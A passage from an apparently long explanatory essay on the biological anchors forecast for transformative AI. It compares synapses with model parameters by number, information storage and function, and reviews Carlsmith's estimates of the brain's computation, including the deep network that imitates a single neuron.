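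Kokotajlo's solution was to lower the estimated number of parameters the model needs. This is sensible, but it means he concedes that brain size does not determine the estimate, because the size then depends on how well developers can train a network, and the brain provides no information about that. Jacob Hilton thought the benefit of the discovery should count only if it exceeded the progress forecasters had already expected, and he did not think it came close to several years' worth of progress.

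A fixed size would make sense if some necessary ability could not appear in networks much smaller than a brain, however well developers trained them. The Chinchilla result would then mean that training a large enough network properly takes more compute than researchers had thought. Cotra suspected that the ability to learn quickly might depend on size in this way, but her calculation includes no measure of performance that could show whether a smaller model had that ability.

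### Better algorithms as a falling requirement

Alexander illustrates the danger of extrapolating the wrong quantity with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist doesn't know about rockets, but notices that the Moon travels through space and asks when ships will be as large as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long. If ship lengths double every 18 years, they reach 350 kilometres in 2052. Alexander uses this as the Moon's diameter, though the real figure is about ten times larger, and he admits to adjusting the numbers to reach Cotra's date.

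Cotra answers that computation and understanding can substitute for each other. With enough computation, someone who understood nothing about intelligence could rerun evolution until it produced a mind, and each advance in understanding reduces the computation needed. Her forecast therefore treats any new method as a reduction in the computation required. Alexander jokes that the Victorian could offer a similar defence, since a long enough ship stood on its end would reach space.

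The defence is stronger for AI because researchers have measured how much compute better algorithms save. Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody had one to improve directly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her as saying that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecast.

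Her approach can in principle answer nostalgebraist's objection. A forecaster can add the extra data to the estimate of training compute, then subtract the benefit of the discovery as algorithmic progress. The approach also partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, since the first transformative model need not resemble the one in the calculation. But the forecaster still has to estimate how far the compute requirement can fall, and can't use the brain to do so.

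Cotra assumed that by 2100 better algorithms could reduce training compute by at most a factor of about 100 for the short-horizon anchor, 1,000 for the medium and 10,000 for the long. Since training compute varies roughly with the square of the compute needed to run the model, these reductions are equivalent to making the model about 10, 30 and 100 times smaller. A model that started at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then need 1e15, 3e14 or 1e14. All three figures are within a factor of ten of her central estimate for the brain, and at least a thousand times above Byrnes's preferred figure of 1e11. If algorithms did become about 730 times more efficient between 2020 and 2026, they have already passed her limit for the short horizon and come close to the one for the medium.

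## Whether a synapse is equivalent to a parameter

Comparisons of models with brains often treat one parameter as one synapse. By that rule, a model with 1e12 parameters is a hundredth the size of a brain with 1e14 synapses, and a model with Cotra's median of 3e14 parameters is about the size of a brain. The rule can mean that a model needs as many parameters as a brain has synapses (equal number), that a parameter stores as much information as a synapse (equal storage), or that the two do the same job (equal function). Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a parameter might store exactly as much as a synapse, while a model needs far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses because it uses each parameter in many places.

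### Counting synapses

Researchers estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting them in a small piece of tissue and scaling up, either by volume or by the number of neurons.

One of the largest synapse counts comes from MICrONS, which mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, 2025). The team cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes for six months, and used neural networks to find synapses in the images. The networks found 524 million. A manual check of 70 small samples suggested that 96% of these were real and that the networks had found 89% of the synapses present. Correcting for both errors gives about 565 million (524 × 0.96 ÷ 0.89).

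The block measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, so it had about 6e8 synapses per cubic millimetre. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* gives about 1e9 for mouse cortex. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses an average of 5e8 for mammals, based on evidence that density hardly varies with brain size. If the grey matter of a human cortex fills about 500 cubic centimetres, it would have 2.5e14 to 5e14 synapses at densities of 5e8 to 1e9 per cubic millimetre.

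Scaling by neurons gives a wider range. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, 86 billion neurons have about 9e13 to 9e14 synapses, the source of the usual range of 1e14 to 1e15. The larger part of the MICrONS block has 337 million synapses and about 84,000 neurons, or about 4,000 synapses per neuron, which would put the human brain at 3.4e14. But neurons vary too much for one average to be reliable. The inhibitory neurons whose output fibres the MICrONS team checked made from 99 to 14,019 synapses each. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few inputs. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, notes that published counts of both neurons and synapses vary widely.

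A parameter could also correspond to a connected pair of neurons rather than to a single synapse. In a simple network, one parameter links one unit to another, but two neurons often touch in several places. *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release* (Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues, 2016) found an average of three contacts per connection between two particular types of neuron, in both rats and humans. The simulated cortex in *Digital Reconstruction of the Neuro-Glia-Vascular Architecture* has about 37 million synapses but only 8 million connections, or 4.6 synapses per connection. If a parameter corresponds to a connected pair, a brain with 1e14 synapses has the equivalent of only 2e13 to 3e13 parameters.

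These uncertainties are small compared with those in Cotra's estimate, whose middle 95% spans eight orders of magnitude. Knowing the exact number of synapses would do little to narrow that range, because the main uncertainty is whether the number of synapses predicts the number of parameters at all. That depends on what a synapse and a parameter can each store and do.

### What a synapse can store

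A synapse can store information in its strength only if the brain can set that strength precisely. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer et al., 2015) estimated this precision from anatomy. Many excitatory synapses sit on spines, small bulges on the branches of the receiving neuron, and a larger spine generally means a stronger synapse.

The researchers looked for synapses with the same history, which should have ended up the same size. Occasionally one neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron, so both synapses have experienced the same activity on each side. In a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and containing 449 synapses, they found ten such pairs, and added seven from two other animals. The spines in each pair were nearly identical in volume, with a typical standard deviation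 of about 8% of the pair's average.

Volume varied 60-fold across all the spines. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, each roughly 17% larger than the one below, so a spine's size can store 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26). Neighbouring sizes count as distinguishable if an ideal observer would tell them apart 69% of the time. Requiring 76% reduces the number of sizes to 23 and the storage to 4.5 bits.

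Later estimates are somewhat lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the ten pairs from the original block and found 24 sizes, plus or minus about five. Each spine would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but they are not, which lowers the figure to 4.1. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* finds only 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals and brain regions. Its estimate for the rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and it attributes the difference from Bartol's figure to a different method of calculation.

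### What a parameter can store

Researchers can measure storage in a language model more directly, because they control everything it learns. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person's details were drawn at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so they contain about 47 bits of information.

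After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. At that rate, a person's details take up about 23 parameters. With 100 exposures, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of two.

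Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Since random text has no patterns to learn, a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Better predictions let a compression program encode the text in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised.

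As the researchers added more sequences, each model memorised more until it plateaued at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits did not increase how much the model memorised.

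The result depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a finished model. With some other base models, the measured storage was zero for the largest datasets, because the adapter had not fully learned any single sequence by the end of training. Such measurements are lower bounds, since longer or better training might store more.

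### The totals

Multiplying these figures by the number of synapses or parameters gives a total for each system.

| System | Bits per synapse or parameter | Total bits | Equivalent file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 synapses | 1.9 | 1.9e14 | 24 terabytes |
| 1e14 synapses | 4.7 | 4.7e14 | 59 terabytes |
| 1e12 parameters | 2 | 2e12 | 250 gigabytes |
| 1e12 parameters | 3.6 | 3.6e12 | 450 gigabytes |
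| 3e14 parameters (Cotra's median) | 2 | 6e14 | 75 terabytes |

The brain's total storage is about 50 to 240 times that of a model with 1e12 parameters. Most of the gap comes from the brain having a hundred times as many synapses as the model has parameters, because a synapse and a parameter appear to store similar amounts. This comparison is the best evidence that the two store equal amounts, but the synapse and parameter measurements are of different things.

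Bartol and colleagues' figure of 4.7 bits per synapse is based on an estimate of how many states a synapse could take. Nobody stored that much information in a synapse and read it back, whereas the figures for parameters describe information that researchers recovered from the output of a trained model.

A fairer comparison would count the states of both the synapse and the parameter. A 16-bit parameter can take about 65,000 values, but it doesn't need that many to store what it knows. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each parameter to one of 256 values lost no knowledge, while rounding to one of 16 reduced storage from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. With their rounding method, a parameter needs between 16 and 256 values to hold its 2 bits. A synapse's 26 sizes are near the bottom of that range, so the two still look broadly similar.

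Comparing how much information can be recovered is harder. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), theorists had well-established ways to measure the information in neurons' firing, but no framework for the information in their connections. The paper proposes one for an idealised network that recalls whole patterns, which is still far from measuring what a living brain has stored.

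Theory also suggests that a synapse with more possible strengths doesn't always hold more memories. A synapse has a limited range of strengths, so new learning gradually overwrites old. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* finds that in a small group of synapses, the information each one stores hardly depends on how many strengths it can take. In a large group, each synapse stores more information if it can take more strengths, but less as the group grows. The analysis covered synapses with up to about eight strengths, so applying it to synapses with 26 is an extrapolation.

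The brain's total may also be too high because synapses can duplicate information. The two synapses in one of Bartol's pairs have almost the same strength, so together they store about 4.7 bits rather than 9.4. If the brain spreads each memory over many synapses, multiplying the bits per synapse by the number of synapses counts the same information repeatedly. The figures for parameters already account for duplication, because the researchers measured a whole model's storage and divided it by the number of parameters.

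The total could also be too low, because it leaves out the information stored in the choice of which neurons connect. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats a synapse's location as storing information separately from its strength. Choosing one partner from 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, twice Bartol's estimate for strength. *Cellular computation and cognition* calculates that the pattern of connections could hold 1e20 bits if any of the cortex's 1e10 neurons could connect to any other, but 1e11 bits if each neuron could only make or break links with ten others. The first figure is 200,000 times the 4.7e14 bits in the table, and the second is 0.02% of the table's figure.

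The storage capacity of synapses is a poor guide to how much a person knows. Byrnes puts the knowledge in an adult brain at no more than 100 gigabytes, or 0.008 bits per synapse. That is about 600 times less than Bartol's estimate of what a synapse can hold. A model with 1e12 parameters could store more than 100 gigabytes.

### Differences in function

A parameter multiplies a number by a fixed amount. A synapse does something similar when a spike arrives, but with several complications that have different effects on how many parameters it would take to replace the synapse.

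One difference is that training can change a parameter's sign, whereas a neuron's output synapses are generally all excitatory or all inhibitory. To imitate a parameter that changes sign, a brain can adjust the balance between an excitatory route and an inhibitory one, but this takes at least two synapses. The two kinds of synapse also differ in shape. *Study of the Size and Shape of Synapses* (Santuy, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) measured 6,891 synapses in rat cortex and found that the inhibitory ones were larger on average in every layer.

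Synapses are also unreliable. A spike often arrives without releasing any chemical signal, so the receiving neuron would have to average over many spikes to detect a synapse's exact strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many:

spikes needed = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

Here p is the probability that a spike causes a release, and 0.083 is the 8% precision of the paired spines. If p is 0.1, the neuron needs about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second. If p is 0.5, it needs 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. A brain that has to react within a second can't wait that long, but it can average over many synapses that carry the same signal. Several synapses would then again be equivalent to one parameter.

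Human synapses may transmit signals more reliably than rat synapses. In the connections that Molnár and colleagues studied, each human synapse had an average of 6.2 sites that could release a signal, compared with 1.6 in rats. If each site independently had a 20% chance of releasing, a human synapse would transmit about 75% of spikes and a rat synapse about 30%. This difference is also a reason to be cautious about applying storage estimates from rats to humans.

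Short-term changes, by contrast, are a reason to count each synapse as more parameters. During a rapid burst of spikes, a synapse that rarely releases neurotransmitter at first tends to strengthen briefly, while one that releases it easily soon weakens. A synapse's effect therefore depends on its recent activity as well as its long-term strength. A parameter stays fixed while a trained model runs, so a program that imitated synapses in detail would have to store at least one more number for each. A language model does have a short-term memory, but stores it in the intermediate results calculated for earlier tokens, not in its parameters.

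Rewiring could have a much larger effect. A brain can remove a synapse and grow another elsewhere, whereas a parameter in a simple network always links the same two units, even if training sets it to zero. To allow for every possible connection among 1e10 cortical neurons, such a network would need 1e20 parameters, nearly all of them zero. Most of those connections are out of reach in a real brain. If each neuron could connect to ten times as many partners as it has at any one time, a brain with 1e14 synapses would need about 1e15 parameters.

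Storing the wiring also takes memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

One large advantage of parameters over synapses is that a network can reuse them, as Byrnes pointed out about convolutional networks. For example, a filter that detects edges in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has nine parameters, and the network can apply it at about 50,000 positions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A brain would need about 450,000 synapses to look for the same edge at every position. The advantage is smaller for language, because people hear words one after another and can use the same synapses for each.

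Signs, noise and reuse suggest that one parameter can do the work of several synapses, but short-term changes and rewiring suggest that replacing one synapse may take several parameters. Nobody has measured the net effect for a whole brain, so equal function is the weakest of the three claims, and the one-to-one ratio is a convenient assumption.

### Hinton's argument that models use connections better

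In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Geoffrey Hinton argued that large language models have about a hundredth as many connections as the brain but hold far more knowledge than any one person. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, quotes his conclusion in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". If a model holds a hundred times as much knowledge as a person in a hundredth as many connections, it holds 10,000 times as much per connection.

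The storage experiments support part of this argument. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. A brain with 1e14 synapses has about 14,000 synapses for each parameter in such a model.

But the comparison covers only knowledge that people write down. A person's synapses also store how to walk, recognise a friend's face and find the way home, and a quiz about facts tests none of this. Chinchilla also trained on about 230 times as many words as a person takes in by age 30, so it could store a hundred times as many facts while learning less from each word. Hinton's comparison shows that models store more written knowledge in each connection, but not that they learn better from the same experience.

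Knowing facts is also different from using them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 facts, ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 models with published sizes, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Skills such as reasoning, however, have improved relative to model size. Li cites an estimate that ability per parameter on standard tests doubles about every three and a half months.

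This supports Hinton in one respect, since developers have evidently found ways to get more skill from each connection. It also makes the number of stored facts a poor guide to the size of a transformative model. A model that could look facts up might need few parameters to store them. The size it needs would then depend on how far skills can be compressed, which can't be inferred from the number of synapses.

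### Branwen's argument that brains use connections to save data

Branwen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch. GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and if each synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters, as many readings of neuroscience imply, the brain is millions of times larger than GPT-3. But Branwen doubts that GPT-3 knows or does less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does, and finds a figure like a thousandth more plausible. If so, the brain seems to use its capacity very wastefully. Branwen suggests that brains have so many synapses because they have to learn from very little data, and that the surplus helps them find general rules instead of memorising examples.

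A person with 1e14 synapses takes in about 6e9 tokens of language by age 30, or one token for every 17,000 synapses. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. Relative to the amount of language each learns from, the brain has over 300,000 times as many synapses as Chinchilla has parameters.

In Branwen's proposed mechanism, a model in ordinary training quickly reduces its errors by memorising examples and picking up shortcuts, and then gets stuck with them. A much larger network has more ways to keep changing without getting worse. If the trainer makes large corrections and discourages memorising, such a network might move past the shortcuts and arrive at a rule that also works in unfamiliar cases. Something like this happens in "grokking", when a small network first memorises the answers to a set of arithmetic problems and starts solving new ones only after much more training.

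This would explain why people forget most of what they read and nearly all of their early childhood, but often generalise better than models. Researchers have also found that larger models typically learn more from each example. Branwen adds that some people with extraordinary memories have trouble with abstraction, though the evidence for this is mostly individual cases.

Existing measurements do not favour the idea. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text began to generalise when the data exceeded their capacity, perhaps because they could no longer store every example separately. A lifetime of language comes to at most about 1e11 bits, a thousandth of what 1e14 synapses could store at one bit each. A network with that much spare capacity could memorise everything without having to learn general rules. People's other senses supply more data, but Branwen considers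 most of it too repetitive to close the gap. So if Branwen is right, something in the brain must prevent it from just memorising.

The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted points the same way. It puts the avoidable part of a language model's prediction error at

406 ÷ P^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 6e9 tokens, increasing the model from 3e8 to 1e14 parameters lowers the result from 1.28 to 0.76, and no number of parameters could bring it below 0.75. Chinchilla, with its far larger supply of text, gets 0.25. Under this law, a brain-sized model that read only as much as a person would be much worse at predicting text than Chinchilla.

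Branwen would reply that the law describes ordinary training, and that a different method could follow a better law. Nobody has demonstrated such a method at scale, and Branwen calls the proposal "unlikely".

If Hinton is right that models make better use of their connections, a transformative model could have far fewer parameters than Cotra's median estimate of 3e14. Branwen guesses that the new kind of training might need about 1e14, which is close to Cotra's median, but expects that developers could then remove most of the parameters and run a much smaller model. An estimate based on the brain would then be reasonable for the model's size during training but too high for the compute needed to run it.

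### A test of whether parameters can replace data

The two arguments share the premise that people store little written knowledge for the number of synapses they have. They differ on whether the remaining synapses help people learn from fewer examples, so a better measurement of bits per synapse would not settle the disagreement.

Researchers could test this by training models with 1e9 to 1e14 parameters on the same text of about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears. They would need to try several training methods at each size, including the one Branwen proposes, and measure how many examples each model needed to learn an unfamiliar task. If that number kept falling up to 1e14 parameters, it would support Branwen's explanation for the brain's size. If it levelled off at 1e11 whatever the method, the brain's extra synapses would probably have some other purpose, and Hinton's view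 that models use their connections better would look stronger.

Branwen suggests starting with arithmetic, where researchers can generate as many problems as they like. They would set aside the hardest 0.1% and compare how quickly errors on them fall under ordinary training and under the new method. The new method would pass the test if it improved faster on these hard problems as training increased, even if it did worse on easy ones.

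The full experiment would take less computation than the model's size suggests. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one pass of a model with 1e14 parameters through 100 million words takes about 8e22 FLOP, a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-3. A hundred passes would take about three times as much as training PaLM did. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times more.

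## Brain operations per second and the running cost of a model

Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation, 1e15 FLOP/s, matches the best guess in Carlsmith's study, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right program to do any mental task a human brain can do.

A number of FLOP that is enough to match the brain may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when the only example is an old one nearby. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, the planner also has to work out how many bricks could replace a steel beam. The brain is like the steel bridge, because nobody thinks it literally performs FLOP.

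Carlsmith based his estimates on the brain's mechanisms, artificial systems that do part of its work, its energy supply and its capacity for communication. He puts most weight on the mechanisms, as he explains in a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

### Estimating from the brain's mechanisms

A process inside a brain cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced those signals could therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation covers the spikes that arrive at synapses:

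FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 3e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 1e13 | about 1e15 | 1e17 |

The low and high values are Carlsmith's. The middle column takes the midpoint of each range on a log scale.

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith's rate is much lower because spikes use too much energy for neurons to fire that often. He relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Lennie, who put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second per neuron. At 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

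One FLOP per spike is enough to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high value of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated effects. For example, a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allowed 40 FLOP for reproducing this.

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, but a program may have to update each one many times between spikes. The cost for 1e11 neurons depends on the model:

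- A simple unit from an artificial network takes 1 FLOP. Updating it every 10 milliseconds comes to 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model reproduces many of the firing patterns that neuroscientists see in real neurons. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s in total.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of ions across the membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith thinks this is more detail than the brain's tasks require.

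He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning as well. Many of the changes in learning are rare compared with spikes. In adult mice, for instance, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines appear or disappear in two weeks. But some learning rules require tracking several changing quantities at every synapse, and he considers learning one of his largest uncertainties.

The estimates for synapses, firing and learning all have an upper end of about 1e17 FLOP/s, so Carlsmith gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Adding the three estimates would triple the upper end, which matters little when the range spans a factor of 10,000.

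Carlsmith adds no computation for the brain's other ways of signalling. There are about as many glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each took as much computation as a neuron. Electrical synapses, which let ions flow directly from one neuron to another, could add more. A program might have to update them every millisecond, while an ordinary synapse needs an update only when a spike arrives, about once a second. Electrical synapses would then take more computation in total than ordinary ones unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer. He leaves them out mainly because experts consider their role minor.

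The most important assumption is that a program needs to update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If the program instead updated every synapse each millisecond, at 1 FLOP per update, it would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s for the synapses alone.

### Scaling up from part of the brain

If a program does the work of a known fraction of the brain, dividing its FLOP/s by that fraction gives an estimate for the whole. Moravec did this for the retina, scaling up by volume. Carlsmith notes that other comparisons give factors from 1,000, counting neurons, to a million, counting synapses. Multiplying Moravec's 1e9 operations a second for the retina by these factors gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain.

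Moravec's figure covers only the detection of edges and motion. Researchers have since trained networks to predict the spikes that leave the retina, which takes far more computation. One network, trained on salamander retinas, would use about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells, or about 1e7 per cell. A human retina has about a million output cells, so predicting its output would take about 1e13 FLOP/s. A network trained on primate retinas implies 1e14. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by a factor of 1,000 to a million gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

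These estimates depend heavily on how many cells share a network. The salamander experiments typically involved 5 to 15 cells, and with that many, the compute needed per cell is about 200 times higher. Carlsmith treats the results as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

He also made an estimate from the visual cortex, using an image classifier that takes 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, he supposes that matching human accuracy would take 100 times more, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing 1e12 by 0.001 or 0.0001 gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Other guesses for these two inputs, which he calls "very made-up", widen the range to between 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s.

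Estimates based on language tasks are lower. Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, estimated that a speech recogniser used 1e9 FLOP/s and did the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies no more than 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. For Google's translation system he used 1e11 FLOP/s and 1%, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s. The systems were the best of the late 2010s, and the percentages are guesses about how much of the brain each task uses.

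### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Erasing one bit releases at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3e-21 joules. The brain uses at most about 20 watts, so it can erase no more than 7e21 bits a second.

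An ordinary computer erases information when it combines two numbers and keeps only the result. An 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform about 1e21 such operations per second. Existing multiplication circuits erase about 500 bits per operation, which would lower the maximum to about 1e19 operations per second.

The brain might exceed this limit if it calculated without erasing much information, and in theory a machine can do almost any calculation that way. Carlsmith doubts that the brain does. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Paul Christiano estimated the limit from the brain's use of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules a second, and he was very confident that it needs at least ten of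 them to do anything as useful as one FLOP. This gives a limit of 2e19 FLOP/s.

Christiano also compared how fast the brain and a V100 chip move data. He estimated that the brain carries 1e11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. A V100 moves 1e12 bytes a second to and from its own memory and 3e11 to other chips. If a good design balances communication and computation, the brain may compute no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s.

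Comparing the brain and the chip on memory supports the opposite conclusion. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. The argument therefore depends on which resource is compared.

The research group AI Impacts based its estimate on a comparison with supercomputers instead. It treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network, and estimated that the brain takes 2e13 to 6e14 such steps a second. Large supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for every such step they can make. Applying that ratio to the brain suggests 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

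### Carlsmith's conclusions

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes, firing and learning | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Retina, detecting edges and motion | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Retina, predicting spikes | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Energy supply (upper limits) | 1e19 to 7e21 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | at most 1e14 |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 |

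Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 1e21 FLOP/s is under 10%. He found the arguments for estimates below his main range stronger than those for estimates above it. For example, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies along only about ten dimensions, so a program might not need to model each neuron separately.

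The methods overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The supercomputer comparison starts from the same spikes and synapses as the mechanistic estimate, and would be wrong by the same factor if neurons fired more often than assumed. Some experts also expected much higher numbers. Participants in a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains leaned towards a level of detail that would take 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s, though people who attend such a workshop may not be typical of neuroscientists.

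High estimates of the brain's computation matter a great deal to the neural network anchors, because training compute rises much faster than the compute needed to run the model. If the brain's computation were 1e21 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, training would take about a trillion times more compute.

### A deep network to imitate one neuron

The most striking evidence for a very high figure comes from the neuroscientists Beniaguev, Segev and London. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and the millisecond at which it would fire. An accurate match required a network with seven layers of 128 units, which accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

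Carlsmith worked out the cost. The simulated cell had 1,278 synapses, and the network looked at 35 time steps of input at once:

- The first layer does 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications per millisecond.
- The other six layers do 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million.
- With one addition for each multiplication and 1,000 milliseconds in a second, the total is about 2e10 FLOP/s.

A brain with 1e11 such neurons would need 2e21 FLOP/s. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study of how neurons combine their inputs, gives the network's size as 9.2 million parameters. That is about 7,200 per synapse in the simulated cell.

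The NMDA receptor caused most of the difficulty. It lets in more current when the voltage around it is already raised, so inputs that arrive together can have a much larger effect than the same inputs arriving separately. When the team removed this effect from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

However, the model needs so much computation mainly because its first layer processes every synapse every millisecond, although almost all of them are silent. The number of layers matters less. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the team's results had nearly levelled off at four layers, but by Carlsmith's arithmetic, dropping the other three would save only about a fifth of the computation.

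A program that computed the first layer only when a spike arrived could reduce that layer's computation about a thousandfold, assuming one spike per synapse per second. With four layers, the total would then be about 3.5e9 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3.5e20 FLOP/s for the brain. That is still 3,500 times the top of Carlsmith's main range, so skipping inactive synapses does not remove the conflict.

Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network could probably do as well, and shared their data so that others could look for one. The size of a network that imitates a neuron also depends on choices that have little to do with the neuron. A similar network in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* has only four layers of 40 units, but it works in steps of 0.2 milliseconds and has 31 million parameters. Using all of them at every step would take 3e11 FLOP/s per neuron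 and 3e22 FLOP/s for a brain, which is above the 7e21 limit from the brain's energy supply.

Detailed simulations of the neuron's physics require even more computation. Beniaguev and colleagues' network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated, and Carlsmith very roughly estimates that simulating a whole brain in such detail would take 1e24 FLOP/s. Unless neurons compute while erasing almost no information, a simulation this detailed does far more computation than the neurons themselves.

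Later researchers have used the same approach to reduce the computation that simulations require. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) trained a network with a built-in memory to reproduce a detailed neuron model, including its NMDA receptors. Their network fired when two inputs arrived close together, as the original model did. In *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, a commentary on this work, Davison and Appukuttan (2022) argued that such networks could make large simulations of the nervous system more efficient. The goal is to copy a neuron faithfully with less computation, rather than to find the program that performs the neuron's function with the least computation.

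### Why imitation can cost more than the job

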